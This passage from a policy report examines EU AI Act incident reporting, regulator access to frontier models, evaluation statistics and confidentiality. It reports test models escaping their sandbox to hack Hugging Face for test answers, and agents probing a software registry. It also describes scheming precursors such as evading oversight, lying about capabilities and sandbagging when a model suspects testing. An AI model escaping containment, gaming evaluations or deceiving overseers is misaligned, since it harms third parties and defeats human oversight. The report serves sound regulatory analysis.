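In the spring, the Commission could only ask for access, because its enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would ensure it got access after that date if necessary. The powers would apply only if the Act covered Mythos Preview.

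CMS thought the model was almost certainly powerful enough for the systemic-risk tier, but doubted that the EU had any authority over it at that point. A company that blocks a model in the EU isn't obviously supplying it there. CMS wondered whether the Act might still apply if someone used the blocked model to hack software in the EU, since the Act also covers output used there. That argument is weak because the provision on output covers AI systems, not the models inside them.

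CMS also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption, since Glasswing was probably not real-world testing. This is debatable, because the companies in Glasswing used the model to repair software that millions of people depend on, which looks more like using a product than testing it.

Farrell argued that the AI Office had possible legal grounds to act even before an official EU release, because the Act applies from the start of training for any model that a company plans to sell in the EU. The Commission takes a similar view of the two-week notice. But the argument depends on the company's plans, and Anthropic could have said it planned to release only a later model in the EU. Farrell would prefer the EU to require authorisation for such models in future.

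Where Glasswing's members used the model may matter most. If Anthropic supplied it to even one member in the EU as part of its business, Anthropic probably placed the model on the market. It is unclear whether Anthropic supplied it to any member there.

#### How the dispute ended

Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to request access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

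The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, and on 12 June Anthropic said it would disable them for everyone. The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. When the restrictions eased, some American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, a newer model that Anthropic had offered to selected partners in June, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on 27 June. ENISA was still waiting for access on 1 July, when the Commission said it would "intensify" the discussions, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

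On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received it three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

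The EU got access to a newer model through negotiation, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and there is no public sign that the Commission used its new power to demand access. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. Its tests can help European organisations defend their networks, but they don't establish whether Anthropic complied with the Act. The agreement also left open whether a restricted release counts as placing a model on the market.

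If the American order had still been in force when the AI Office demanded access, Anthropic might have had to either refuse and face a fine in Europe or agree and break US law.

### When a company must report an incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with the usual safety filters switched off. The models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

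No schedule based on market placement would have warned officials about the unreleased model. The EU has a separate duty for such cases. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in a passage quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

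- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect a link. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then has 60 days to send a final report, which must analyse the root cause. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

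The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 21 July, its first report was due by 26 July. If it already knew on 16 July, the report was due by 21 July, the day of its public announcement. The deadline applies even though the models were still in testing, because signatories to the Code agree to report incidents throughout a model's life.

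The Act itself is less clear. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention hacking, so a break-in that caused little damage might not qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

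American state laws may have required even less. Arnold and Llerena find it unclear whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois covered the incident. Three of the laws' four categories of incident require actual harm, which can mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company has to report only if this happened, but officials might need a detailed report to know whether it did.

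#### Whether testing is exempt

OpenAI could argue that the Act's research exemption covered the whole episode. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as this testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

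Uuk's conclusion is sensible, but the Commission's reasoning for it is awkward. OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face in the course of a commercial activity, so it is hard to see how the attack placed a model on the market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit easily either, because an escape isn't a deliberate trial to gather data, which is how the Act defines such testing.

Two arguments are better. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption couldn't easily protect OpenAI's use of it, because the exemption covers only work done before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI presumably meant to sell the unreleased model or a successor, and the Commission could argue that the duty to assess risks applies while a company develops a model for the market.

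Lagodinsky thinks the Act may need updating if the exemption turns out to be broad, because the risk arises once the technology exists, even before the public gets it. The AI Office is already asking about that earlier stage. Its first information requests covered whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

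#### Who told Brussels, and when

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

But OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is unclear whether OpenAI did so before publishing its blog post on 21 July. If it did, Benifei was wrong about the AI Office, although members of Parliament may still have read the news online. If OpenAI reported the incident a few days later, Benifei was right, but the company may still have met the Code's deadline, and the Code doesn't require companies to tell officials before the public.

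Incidents that OpenAI didn't report are better evidence for Benifei's concern. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it couldn't confirm claims that they had looked for flaws to exploit. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report.

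According to Euractiv, OpenAI also failed to report that its agents had used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. But *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying, in a statement about that case, that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Both accounts could be right if Regnier meant the report on Hugging Face.

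Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" quite narrowly. The Code leaves some room for this. A company that classifies an event as a near miss may only have to update its Model Report, with a "reasonable amount of time" to do so instead of five days. If officials had heard about both May incidents when they happened, they would have had about two months' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI may not have known about the incidents then, and the deadline starts only when the company finds out.

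By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But the reporting duty in China's 2023 Generative AI Measures concerns unlawful content in services offered to the public. If an unreleased Beiyan model broke into another company's systems, Beiyan's duty to report it would presumably have to come from China's general cybersecurity rules.

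### Reporting early signs of danger

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, want companies to report before any incident, when their own tests first find a skill that could lead to a dangerous capability. They argue that existing rules and promises are vague about what companies should share and usually let them share it too late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish its safety report until 8 August, 86 days later.

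One proposal is to break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. For example, a burglar who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires steady hands and some knowledge of how locks work. Developers would agree on a list of these skills for each danger and arrange them in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

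The worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. In the first zone, the model can reason about itself. In later zones, it can reason about who oversees it, see a need to evade that oversight, and lie about its capabilities. By the last zone, it can cheat in evaluations without anyone noticing.

A company would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as the company found it. The institute would protect the information more strictly in the higher zones, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with institutes abroad that could keep it safe.

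For Heron, the steps might be explaining a flaw in a program, crashing the program, taking control of it, and combining several flaws to move across a network. Suppose Heron first takes control of a program on 1 May, a month into its training. Under this proposal, Larkfield would report that immediately, more than 15 weeks before the launch on 17 August. Under the Code, it could wait to report the result until it submits the Model Report.

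#### False alarms, workload and leaks

A precursor is necessary for a dangerous capability but doesn't guarantee it. The earliest zones may also be too easy to reach, since officials would learn almost nothing from a report that Heron can reason about itself. False reassurance is another risk, because a model might learn to hack by a route that nobody put on the list.

Tests can also be wrong. Suppose Larkfield checks Heron for 12 early signs every week for ten weeks, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a skill that isn't there. Larkfield would expect

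12 × 10 × 0.05 = 6 false alarms.

If 15 companies each did the same for one model, officials would get about 90. A second, independent test before each report would reduce Larkfield's expected number from 6 to 0.3, but it would cause a short delay and perhaps a few missed warnings.

Even accurate reports take time to read, and the AI Office is already short of staff. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports on unreleased models, which would also give companies less reason to rush their tests just before a launch. For events that need a quick response, they suggest a simple notice first and details later. Both ideas would reduce the workload, but a quarterly report could arrive nearly three months after Larkfield noticed Heron's new skill. A periodic report for the lower zones and an immediate notice for the highest would work better.

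Companies might also worry about leaks. From a leaked mid-training report, competitors could learn what Larkfield is building, and thieves could learn which weights are worth stealing. Pistillo and Stix think companies would trust safety institutes because these don't compete with them. The EU's AI Office doesn't compete with them either, but it can fine Larkfield, which may make Larkfield less willing to look for early signs or report them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise their reports and combine them with those of other companies. But there are so few companies at the frontier that an official could often guess which one had sent a report.

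A more modest version would require an immediate report only when a model reached the last zone before the company's own risk tier and a second test confirmed the result. Larkfield might then send one or two notices during Heron's training instead of dozens. The AI Office would still learn of the danger weeks before launch if Larkfield's testers had given Heron the debugger.

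## What a regulator can learn from a report

Larkfield's testers got Heron to exploit 6 of 40 planted flaws, and outside experts later got it to exploit 19. Both figures are accurate, but neither tells an official how dangerous it would be to release Heron. A report might answer four different questions about a model:

- What did it do in tests?
- What could it do if someone put in more effort?
- How likely is it to cause harm when people use it?
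- Do its safeguards hold?

The score of 6 answers the first question and gives a minimum for the second, since Heron can evidently exploit at least those six flaws. The score is weak evidence of how likely harm is, because that also depends on how many people try to misuse Heron and how well their victims protect themselves. If the testers switched off Heron's safeguards to measure its full ability, as they should, the score doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

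### Which information answers which question

Kolt and colleagues list eight kinds of information that developers could report, in three categories. This report adds the table's last column, which matches each kind to the four questions.

| Category | What the developer reports | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical reports on its best systems, with training methods and capabilities | What the model did in tests |
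| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, including computing power, data and objectives | Very roughly, what more effort could achieve |
| Development and deployment | Current and expected uses, with usage statistics | How likely harm is |
| Risks and harms | Results of internal and external safety evaluations | What the model did in tests, and whether safeguards hold if the testers left them on |
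| Risks and harms | Actual harms, incidents and near misses | How likely harm is, and whether safeguards hold |
| Risks and harms | Evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or deception | What the model did in tests, and the minimum it could do with more effort |
| Mitigations | Training against harmful behaviour, measures against misuse, and monitoring | Whether safeguards hold |
| Mitigations | Security, staff and customer screening, and audits, including cases where these failed | Whether safeguards hold |

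Nothing on the list directly measures what more effort could achieve, so officials have to infer it from how the company ran its tests. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to document the code and data behind their evaluations. That would help a great deal, because an official with Larkfield's code and access to Heron could rerun the test with the debugger.

Before a launch, the likelihood of harm is the hardest of the four to establish. Suppose Heron succeeds in 5% of attempts at a certain attack, and its filters stop 99% of requests for help with it. If people make 10,000 such requests a year, the expected number of successful attacks is

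10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

If they make only 100 requests a year, the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Larkfield can measure the 5% and the 99%, but it can only guess the number of requests before customers start using Heron. Even with a filter that stops 99% of these requests, someone who rewords a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through (1 − 0.99^100), if the attempts are independent and Larkfield doesn't close the account first.

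Companies often give likelihoods in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with separate lines of evidence, some of which show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If one official takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, they could disagree about whether to accept the risk without realising why.

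The same document shows why a good test score doesn't prove that safeguards work in practice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A filter can stop nearly everything in a test and still miss dangerous requests if the company doesn't apply it to all the traffic it should cover.

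### What no success in 50 attempts means

Suppose Larkfield asks Heron to take over a simulated office network. Heron fails in all 50 attempts, and the Model Report gives the result as 0 out of 50.

If Heron's true chance of success is p per attempt, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

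The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.8%. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.058)^10 ≈ 0.45.

This is an upper limit, and Heron's true rate may well be zero. To show an official that the rate is below 1%, Larkfield has to run about 300 attempts without a success, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. Running that many is easy when each attempt takes a minute, but expensive when the model has to work through a whole network.

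The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker works under the same conditions as the testers. The 5.8% therefore accounts for chance, but not for testers putting too little effort into getting the model to succeed. If Heron failed all 50 times because it lacked one tool, it would probably fail the next ten times too, but it might succeed as soon as someone gave it the tool.

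Heron's hacking score of 6 out of 40 gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 30% for its true success rate, if the 40 programs are a fair sample of similar programs. The experts' score of 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, is far outside that range. Larkfield could have calculated its margin of error correctly and still misled an official, because the margin applies only to Heron without the debugger.

Some of the best-known public results come from even smaller samples. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model scored 0 out of 10. A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Mythos Preview was probably better than the others, since several models all scored zero, but ten attempts are too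 few to show that the others couldn't complete the attack.

### Why the same model can get different scores

Weak elicitation is the most obvious reason, and an official can sometimes detect it from the report. AISI sets a budget for how many tokens a model may use in a test. GPT-4o, an older model, stopped improving long before it reached its budget of 10 million, so a larger one would hardly have helped it. AISI has given later models up to 100 million. An official should therefore ask for scores at several budgets. If Heron's score is still rising at the largest one, Larkfield hasn't found the limit of what Heron can do.

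Companies also count successes differently. In AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, where a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the score is the average success rate on a single try. Other tests count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several tries. Epoch AI had to deal with several such methods when it combined hacking results from different organisations. The table applies these methods to an imaginary model with a 10% chance of solving any task on each try.

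| Test | Tries allowed per task | Score of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag exercises | 1 | 10% |
| Anthropic's test on financial contracts that run as software | 8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises | 12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | 16 | 81% |

A score of 81% over 16 tries looks far more alarming than 10% on one try, although the model is the same. The one-try rate matters if a failed attack alerts the victim, and the 16-try rate matters if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Officials can't compare two companies' scores without knowing how many tries each allowed.

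The highest possible score varies too. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, and a model must use each one to run its own code on the target. Its developers estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploits 292 flaws has a raw score of 33%, which is about half of that maximum.

A company can also make its report look better by choosing which results to include. Suppose Heron's true rate is 15%, and Larkfield runs its test of 40 programs five times, using different programs each time. The average score would be 6, but the lowest of the five would typically be 3 or 4. If Larkfield reported only the lowest score, every figure in the report would still be correct. The Code requires Larkfield to include all the results relevant to understanding the risk, but officials can't enforce this unless they notice that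 something is missing. To help them notice, Larkfield could list its planned tests in the Framework, which the AI Office receives months before the launch, and the Office could then compare that list with the Model Report.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do worse on a task. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because the model may recognise every attempt as a test. The problem mainly affects conclusions about how a model tends to behave. A refusal during a test shows much less than a successful break-in to a network, which shows that the model has that ability even if it suspected a test.

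### What independent tests established about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed that the model was much better at finding software flaws and much better at exploiting them. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared both claims with all the public evidence it could find.

The claim about exploiting flaws held up. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5 months). Some people had doubted that Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5, partly because several evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A report that names the model but not the version can therefore be accurate but already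 out of date when the regulator receives it.

The claim about finding flaws was harder to judge. In 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

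AISI tested the model directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement in multi-step attacks. But as Quinn reported, AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because the test networks were vulnerable. So even a government institute with its own tests and staff could only partly answer the question about harm. To answer it fully, AISI would have needed a realistic network with people defending it, which is much harder to build than a set of planted flaws.

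### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR, an evaluation organisation, checked several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026 with very different levels of access. It had some non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's claim in February that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR (2026) updated its review to cover them.

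METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, half the time that is appropriate under the Code for most risks and methods. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The check was largely an independent reading of the company's own figures, though an official who saw METR's name on the summary might take it for an independent measurement.

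METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report when it reviewed the section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

METR got much deeper access for its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true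 figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so, as with Heron, the stated margin left out the choices that most affected the result.

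METR also collected informal polls in which staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate also measures something different from the 1.1 figure, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Officials would have formed very different pictures of Anthropic depending on whether it reported only the 12 or only the 1.1.

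#### The public and the private version

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

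The public sentence was defensible, but the difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at roughly two. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects such a rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

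In August, a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was still below the threshold, when the private version showed that it was too close to the threshold to tell. Unlike METR, the AI Office can demand the private version of such a document if it needs it to judge whether a provider is complying. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway.

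Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. Even with access to the evidence, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. An official with full access should therefore expect to understand the company better, but not to get a single certain number.

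### What company frameworks add

An official also needs to know what a company will do about a result. Larkfield's Framework is supposed to settle this in advance, so that a score of 19 leads to particular safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how well real companies had done this in 12 frameworks published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

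Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't simply due to an impossible standard. The gap between the median and this combined score was largest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Companies can copy banks' internal audit practices, but nobody has a finished method for estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system.

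All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. If Larkfield wrote that it "may consider" stronger filters when Heron's hacking score reached 16, an official couldn't predict what the company would do at 19, or prove afterwards that it had broken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

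The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company might run excellent tests despite a thin framework, or ignore a good one. The scored frameworks also date from 2025 or earlier, while the Code now requires signatories to set out measurable tiers and the reasons for them. The AI Office could score the Frameworks it has received in the same way to see whether the Code has made them more specific, which would take little work.

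### What many reports add

A regulator that holds reports from several companies can learn things that a single report, however honest, can't show, such as whether a result is normal for its time. Epoch AI could say that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead because it had scores for many earlier models.

Comparing results across models can also reveal weak testing. The security company Irregular developed a test in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, and confirmed to Epoch AI that the results from different companies are comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. If Larkfield reported zero for Heron while other models with similar training scored 20%, an official would have good reason to ask about the debugger, although Heron might simply be worse at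 hacking.

In METR's study, comparing developers revealed a difference that Anthropic's data alone would not have shown. METR's estimate of the speed-up on the benchmark index was 1.9 using only Anthropic's models and 1.4 using models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An authority with full reports from every company would have a better chance of finding out which explanation is right.

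A regulator can miss a trend if it hears only about released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The results for unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. Under the Code, the AI Office mostly receives test results when a company releases a model, so it would have to specifically request results for unreleased models.

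China's CAC has far more reports than the AI Office, but its reports are hard to compare because each company writes its own test questions. The CAC could learn more by adding 100 questions of its own to every company's test. The AI Office could similarly ask every provider to run one common test of hacking capabilities under fixed conditions, alongside the provider's own tests.

However, common tests become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A regulator would need to replace its common test regularly, and keep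 the questions secret so that companies couldn't train their models on them.

#### The staff and data it takes

METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company. At that rate, one question at each of ten companies would take 275 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff for a year. Covering the Code's four compulsory risks in the same depth would take about 24 staff. A safety unit of 100, the size the Code's chairs wanted, could do that, though it would also have other work, and new models arrive more than once a year.

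A regulator doesn't have to employ all these people itself. METR already gives technical assistance to the AI Office, and Kolt and colleagues suggest sending reports on hacking and biological risks to the agencies that specialise in them. But outsiders can have conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An official with a legal right to the information has less reason to worry about losing access.

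The company's data matters as much as the number of readers. To interpret Heron's score, an official would want to know:

- which version of Heron Larkfield tested, and with which safeguards;
- how many programs and attempts there were;
- which tools and how many tokens Heron could use;
- which other tests Larkfield ran, including abandoned ones;
- whether Heron showed any sign of suspecting a test.

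This would fit on one page and would probably be more useful than many pages of argument about why the risk is acceptable, because each item is either true or false.

### Whether an imperfect report is still worth having

A defender of reporting could accept all these weaknesses and still want the reports, because a report records what a company said about its model on a certain date. If Heron later breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators can look up which tests Larkfield ran, what it knew and why it considered the risk acceptable. METR was able to show how Anthropic's public wording differed from its private estimate only because Anthropic had written both down.

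Writing a report can also make a company look for problems. Anthropic's August report disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, along with other mistakes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic volunteered a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He reasonably adds that this assumes the company isn't silently leaving out the worst of it.

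Such omissions can lead to fines. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company with billions in revenue would barely notice a fine of that size, but it might worry about being found to have broken its commitments.

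Liability deters companies from lying but does little to make them test thoroughly. Larkfield told the truth when it reported 6 out of 40, so nobody could fine it for a false statement. It could have been fined if it had also falsely claimed that its testers gave Heron every tool a serious attacker would use. Liability may also make reports vaguer, since a lawyer has good reason to change "we will pause development" to "we may consider pausing development".

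A regulator can counter this by asking narrow questions. If the AI Office asks whether Heron had a debugger, Larkfield has to answer yes or no. Larkfield could be fined for a false answer, and officials would know from a true one to run the test again.

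## Keeping reported information confidential

Larkfield would lose little by telling officials whether Heron had a debugger, and only a little more if the answer became public. Other information is riskier to share. To check the hacking score properly, an official might want the exploits Heron wrote or even its weights, and someone could steal any extra copy. What companies will tell a regulator therefore depends partly on who else might see it.

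### Three kinds of secret

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. The mix of data that Larkfield used to train Heron is one example. A leak would cost Larkfield money but wouldn't endanger the public, and the secret would lose its value once rivals had caught up.

Technical details of an attack, such as a working exploit, help people cause harm, so almost nobody should have them, including most officials. The main exception is whoever can fix the flaw.

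State-restricted information is anything a government forbids a company to share with other states, such as classified questions about nuclear weapons. Larkfield might be willing to share it with the AI Office but not be allowed to.

A safeguard that works for one of these can be useless for another. The threat of a lawsuit may stop a competitor from using a stolen training method, but it won't stop a criminal gang that nobody can identify. Removing Larkfield's name from an exploit protects the company's reputation but doesn't stop anyone from using the exploit.

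| Item | Kind of secret | Who should not have it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train Heron | Trade secret, mainly before launch | Competitors | Give officials the figure, and publish a rounded one after launch |
| Training methods | Trade secret, though they could also help others build an equally dangerous model | Competitors, and perhaps other states | Describe them to a few officials |
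| A working exploit for hospital software | Attack detail | Everyone except the software's maintainer and a few testers | Tell officials that it worked, and send the exploit to the maintainer |
| A failed safeguard | Attack detail until Larkfield repairs it | Possible attackers | Tell officials at once and the public after the repair |
| Heron's weights | Trade secret and attack tool, and possibly state-restricted | Everyone outside Larkfield | Let officials test Heron on Larkfield's hardware |
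| A classified question about weapons | State-restricted | Anyone without clearance, including other states | Leave any exchange to governments |

Companies and regulators are most likely to disagree about failed safeguards. Suppose a certain phrase turns off Heron's filters. Larkfield has a strong reason to keep the phrase secret until it fixes the problem. After that, the main reason left is embarrassment, but a company can easily keep calling the information commercially sensitive.

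### What EU law promises companies

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets (including source code), national security interests, classified information and the authorities' investigations. Under the Code of Practice, Article 78 also covers whatever signatories send to the AI Office.

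The EU's trade secrets directive sets exceptions to the protection of trade secrets, including for journalism and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Larkfield therefore couldn't rely on Article 78 to conceal a fraud.

Authorities may request only data that they strictly need. They must protect it against hackers and delete it once it has served the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion benefits Larkfield but makes it harder for a regulator to compare Heron with the models of 2028. A sensible reading would let officials keep scores and test conditions for years while deleting exploits within weeks, but the article doesn't draw this distinction.

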